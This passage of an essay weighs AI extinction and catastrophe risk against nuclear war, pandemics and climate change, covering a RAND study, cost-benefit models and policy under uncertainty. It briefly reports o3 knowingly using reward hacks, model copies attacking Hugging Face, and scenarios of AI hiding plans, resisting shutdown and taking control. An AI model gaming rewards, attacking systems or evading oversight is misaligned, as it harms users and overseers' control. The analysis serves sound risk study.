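Some evidence supports these objections. AI has not yet caused a large change in employment or economic growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, and resisting shutdown.

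A dangerous system can cause harm before hospitals and factories adopt it, though. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, and they needed only an internet connection.

Early failures don't always stop people from using a system, either. When METR tested o3, the model could identify its reward hacks as not what the user wanted but used them anyway, and customers went on using it because it was good at other things. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that companies will hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and that competition may force rivals who would rather keep people in charge to do the same. Regulators can prevent this by imposing the same rules on every company, as they do in aviation, but only if they write them in time.

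Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that adoption will be slow, but their argument is more a reason to lower the estimate for AI than to remove AI from the list. The panel's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, is fairly close to their view, and the median expert still attributed about 30% of catastrophic risk to AI in it. Someone who also agrees with them that people will keep control should choose a share below 30%.

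### How hard it is to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks people who talk about extinction from AI underestimate how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a study in which he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to find a scenario where AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

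They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. They considered pathogens more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everybody it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find them to kill them too.

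The third method was to heat the planet with gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. None of the scenarios the team studied could happen by accident.

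However, a system with a misspecified objective might cause extinction without having it as an objective. The town's program cut the water supply even though making people go thirsty was not its objective. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farmland, nobody intends to kill people, but the process continues as long as the survivors' land is worth more as a power plant. RAND's three scenarios don't cover deaths of this kind. But a system that did this deliberately to the whole world would first need enormous power, so Vermeer's other conditions would still be hard to meet.

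The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. One commenter on the reply argues that killing everyone becomes much easier once an AI system controls society, since it could take as long as it needed. If so, most of the difficulty is in gaining control. Humanity's permanent loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe.

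RAND's study is a good reason to assign extinction a lower probability than loss of control. It has much less effect on rankings that count the death of a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe, because a large nuclear war could kill that many people without coming close to killing everyone. The study also supports nuclear war's low place in Ord's table.

### AI and the other dangers

If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, one analyst might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics. Willis and colleagues list the amplification of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among AI's most significant consequences. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) picks out ten hazards, from a list of 302, that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It leaves AI out of the ten and groups it with climate change as a process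 that can create other hazards or make them worse. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) likewise argues that governments can't deal with climate change, weapons of mass destruction and military AI "in isolated silos."

The 2026 panel disagreed in the same way. Experts who attributed a large share of the risk to AI wrote that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI. Those who attributed a smaller share to it thought the other dangers were substantial by themselves.

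Suppose the total risk is 15%, with 10% involving AI and 8% involving pandemics. These add up to 18% because both include the 3 percentage points from pandemics that terrorists design with AI. A government therefore can't use a ranking by category to work out how much risk it would remove by solving either problem. Perfect vaccines would remove 8 points, including the 3 that involve AI. Making every AI system do exactly what its user wants would not remove those 3 points, because their systems were already doing what the terrorists wanted.

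The objection is right about "AI" as a category, but less so about misspecified objectives, which are a specific cause with specific remedies. Analysts can ask how much risk would disappear if developers could specify objectives correctly. That risk would include some disasters usually counted in other categories. For example, Wiener describes a machine that learns war from games and sacrifices its own country to win on points. The result could be a nuclear war, but a better objective would have prevented it.

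### Nuclear war, climate change and falling fertility

Some people think governments should first deal with dangers for which there is better evidence. South Korea's population will almost certainly shrink this century, and the world is already warming, while nobody has seen an AI system take control of anything as large as a country.

However, the evidence in the first two cases is mostly about a trend rather than a catastrophe. Falling fertility can cause serious problems for pensions and hospitals, but it doesn't kill people, and it is not among the six hazards that Willis and colleagues studied. They consider 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world. They put the probability of more than 4°C, which could be a global catastrophe, at under 1%. Climate change can still deserve substantial funding because of the harm it does below that level.

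Nuclear war is a much stronger candidate. The weapons exist, their direct effects are well understood, and there have been several near misses. Shulman and Thornley cite a combined estimate from experts and superforecasters of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of such a war by 2100 would be about 25%. If such a war had a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, mostly through famine, the risk of catastrophe would be about 12%, more than twice the panel's overall estimate of 5% for AI.

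Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at only about 3% over the next hundred years, which would put it below the risk from AI. Researchers also disagree about how badly the smoke from burning cities would damage harvests. So although people know much more about nuclear weapons than about future AI systems, they don't have a much better idea of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is.

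The ranking can also depend on the death toll being considered. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 2% for AI. The order was reversed for extinction, at 0.07% for nuclear war and 0.38% for AI. Someone who accepts these forecasts could therefore rank nuclear war first if they care mainly about deaths in this century, or AI first if they care mainly about humanity's survival.

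Better evidence about a danger makes it easier to plan for, but not more likely. Willis and colleagues warn against looking for solutions only "under the lamppost," where it is easiest to look.

### Distraction from present harms

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Critics have often argued that talk of extinction distracts from these problems, and that the people affected can't wait for the debate about superintelligence to end.

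*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the objection that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were involved, with some reading headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others reading about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms, which concerned participants more than catastrophe throughout. According to the University of Zurich (2025), Hoes concluded that people can discuss long-term risks without becoming less alert to present problems.

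*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents this as an example of a general pattern, in which people who worry about one problem with AI tend to worry about others too. That seems plausible for individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. The experiments did not measure how institutions divide their time or money, so the objection could still be right about them.

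The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that AI forecasts distract people from nuclear war, climate change, financial crises and pandemics. He writes that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop paying attention to because they are worrying about something else. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't test this claim because they asked about AI's own harms.

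Harford also cites the AI forecasters on the AIRO dashboard, who gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and a less than 5% chance of one caused by AI. On these figures, at least two-fifths of the risk comes from something other than AI, and a government that considered only AI would ignore that part.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who build AI. A writer in the magazine Undark suggests that warning about a hypothetical danger costs companies far less than dealing with the harms they cause now. Such warnings also make a company's products sound extremely powerful, which may impress investors. Harford notes that people make forecasts for many reasons besides accuracy, including attention and reputation.

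These motives are a good reason to distrust a company's own estimate, but some of the people warning about AI have given up their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. Axios reports in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies in a post of "gambling with our lives." It is hard to see how the post, which had over 110 million views, served as an advertisement. Companies can also have a motive to understate the risk, since admitting that a product could kill people invites regulation and lawsuits.

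One way to reduce bias from self-interest is to ask people who don't work for AI companies. Their estimates are often lower. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, gave extinction from AI a far lower probability than many people at AI companies do, but a higher one than extinction from any other specific danger they considered. Self-interest might therefore explain some of the largest estimates, but not why people outside the industry also rank AI highly.

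### Does priority need a precise probability?

Harford retells a story about planners at a large computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get it from the company's mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have prevented a bad decision. In other cases, a rough probability may be enough to make a good decision.

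With 8.3 billion people in the world, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.3 million lives in expectation. How much a given measure cuts the risk depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

expected lives saved = population × risk × share of the risk removed

One hypothetical measure costs $10 billion, perhaps for research and independent testing, and removes 1% of the risk. Another costs $12 trillion, about 1% of the world's output for ten years, and removes 20% of the risk.

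| Risk of extinction from AI | Cheap measure: expected lives saved | Cheap measure: cost per life | Costly measure: expected lives saved | Costly measure: cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 million | $1,200 | 166 million | $72,000 |
| 1% | 830,000 | $12,000 | 17 million | $720,000 |
| 0.1% | 83,000 | $120,000 | 1.7 million | $7.2 million |
| 0.01% | 8,300 | $1.2 million | 166,000 | $72 million |

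US agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). By that standard, the cheap measure is worthwhile in every row, and the costly one is if the risk is above about 0.07%. Two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% could therefore agree on both measures. If governments used $1 million per life, which may be more realistic for the world as a whole, the costly measure would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 0.7%, and these two people would disagree about it.

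A measure can be worthwhile without being the best use of the money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programs save a life for very roughly $5,000. The cheap measure beats that only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and the costly one can't beat it at any risk. The probability therefore matters a lot for deciding whether AI should come first, even though it matters little for deciding whether to do something about AI.

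The share of the risk removed is also a guess. If the cheap measure removed only 0.01% of the risk, saving each life would cost a hundred times as much. The measure could also increase the risk, for example by making developers too confident. If there were a 60% chance that it removed 1% of the risk and a 40% chance that it added 1%, the expected reduction would be 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restrictions could increase existential risk is therefore just as important as their doubts about its probability.

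### How much spending economists can justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, began with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP through reduced economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per person. Jones then built a model to find out how much it would be worth spending on AI risk, counting only people who are already alive. In an approximate form, the model recommends spending money if

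E × T × W > 1

where T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and E is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction, half of which people could remove. He sets E at 0.5 and T at 10, and W comes to about 0.6, so the product is 3.

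Spending is therefore worthwhile, and the best amount in the full model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%, because the product is then only 0.3. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 0.3%.

When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%, optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Optimal spending was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

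The cheap measure is worthwhile at a risk of 0.01%, while Jones's model recommends spending nothing at 0.1%, because Jones is much more pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. If his main assumptions applied to the whole world, $10 billion would remove about 0.003% of the risk, not 1%, and the cheap measure would need a risk of about 0.4% to be worthwhile. But the first measures anyone pays for are often the most effective, and a model that treats all spending as one product can miss a few unusually cost-effective measures.

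Economists have also calculated how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In a talk, Jones (2025) considered AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about the value of extra income, people should accept a 33% risk. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. But if AI also cures enough diseases to halve death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 25% even under this second assumption, because the calculation depends on each person's total chance of dying.

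Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, find that a planner acting for humanity should develop transformative AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Jones's highest figure is more than a hundred times that. The figures differ because these economists make different assumptions about the benefits of AI and the value of future lives, not because they disagree about how likely extinction is. Even a precise probability of extinction would therefore not settle whether to build transformative AI.

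### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected-value calculations can produce absurd results if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose somebody counts a quadrillion people who might live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save a thousand lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that reduction would be worth $10 billion. Supporters of almost any project could claim that it reduces the risk by that much, and nobody could prove them wrong. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an unimaginably large reward.

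One solution is to ignore very small probabilities, but many small risks can add up to a much larger one. Suppose a country has 1,000 chemical plants, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of a deadly explosion every year. If every plant ignored risks below 1 in a million, none would take precautions, even though the chance of an explosion somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 2,000 a year.

Shulman and Thornley prefer to leave the quadrillion future people out of government decisions. They point out that an argument based on future people would also require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept, but they think the interests of people alive today are enough to justify much more spending. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, and calculate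 that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

A risk of 1%, or even 0.1%, is too large to raise the problem of Pascal's mugging. People buy insurance and wear seat belts because of smaller risks. The problem does arise for anyone who accepts Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. At that risk, the cheap measure would save about 17 lives in expectation, at $600 million per life. Only the benefit to a very large number of future people could justify spending that much, so Thorstad has good reason to ask for better arguments first.

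### Policies for an uncertain risk

When people can't agree on the probabilities, Willis and colleagues recommend policies that do reasonably well in many futures, even if they aren't the best in any. Analysts write a wide range of scenarios, test each policy against all of them, and look for the conditions under which it fails. Willis and colleagues also favor policies that governments can change as they learn more, and combinations of measures that help against several dangers at once.

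Vermeer's recommendations mostly fit this description. He suggests reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring. These measures would make it harder for either an AI system or a person to cause extinction. He supports AI safety research because it should also reduce smaller, more certain harms. He opposes shutting AI down because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is so uncertain.

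Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows why measures that protect against several dangers at once are attractive. Even if the risk from AI were zero, their other figures would give an average American roughly a 0.4% chance of dying in a nuclear war or engineered pandemic in the next decade. A government that spent money on vaccines because it feared AI-designed viruses would not have wasted it if that fear were mistaken.

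But these measures can't replace work on AI itself. Willis and colleagues list ways to recover from each of the other five hazards, such as stockpiling food or developing vaccines faster. For AI, they write that recovery is "not applicable," because nobody knows what people would have to recover from. Food stocks would help the survivors of a cyberattack on the power grid but wouldn't help people regain control from a system that had taken it permanently, so protection against such a system has to work before it takes control.

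Some preventive measures are cheap. For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which legal measures would do most to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The options included programs for disclosing dangerous flaws and legal protection for researchers who look for them. These would be useful even if misspecified objectives caused nothing worse than a costly series of server hacks.

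A long pause in AI development is much harder to justify without agreement on the probability. If the risk is 10%, a pause that removed a fifth of it would save 166 million lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.01%, the pause would save 166,000, and could easily cause more deaths than that by delaying new medicines. A government that can't tell which figure is closer could decide in advance what evidence would justify a pause, such as independent tests in which a model repeatedly avoids shutdown. It could also make sure it has the legal power to order one. These preparations could save months if the evidence appeared, with little lost otherwise.
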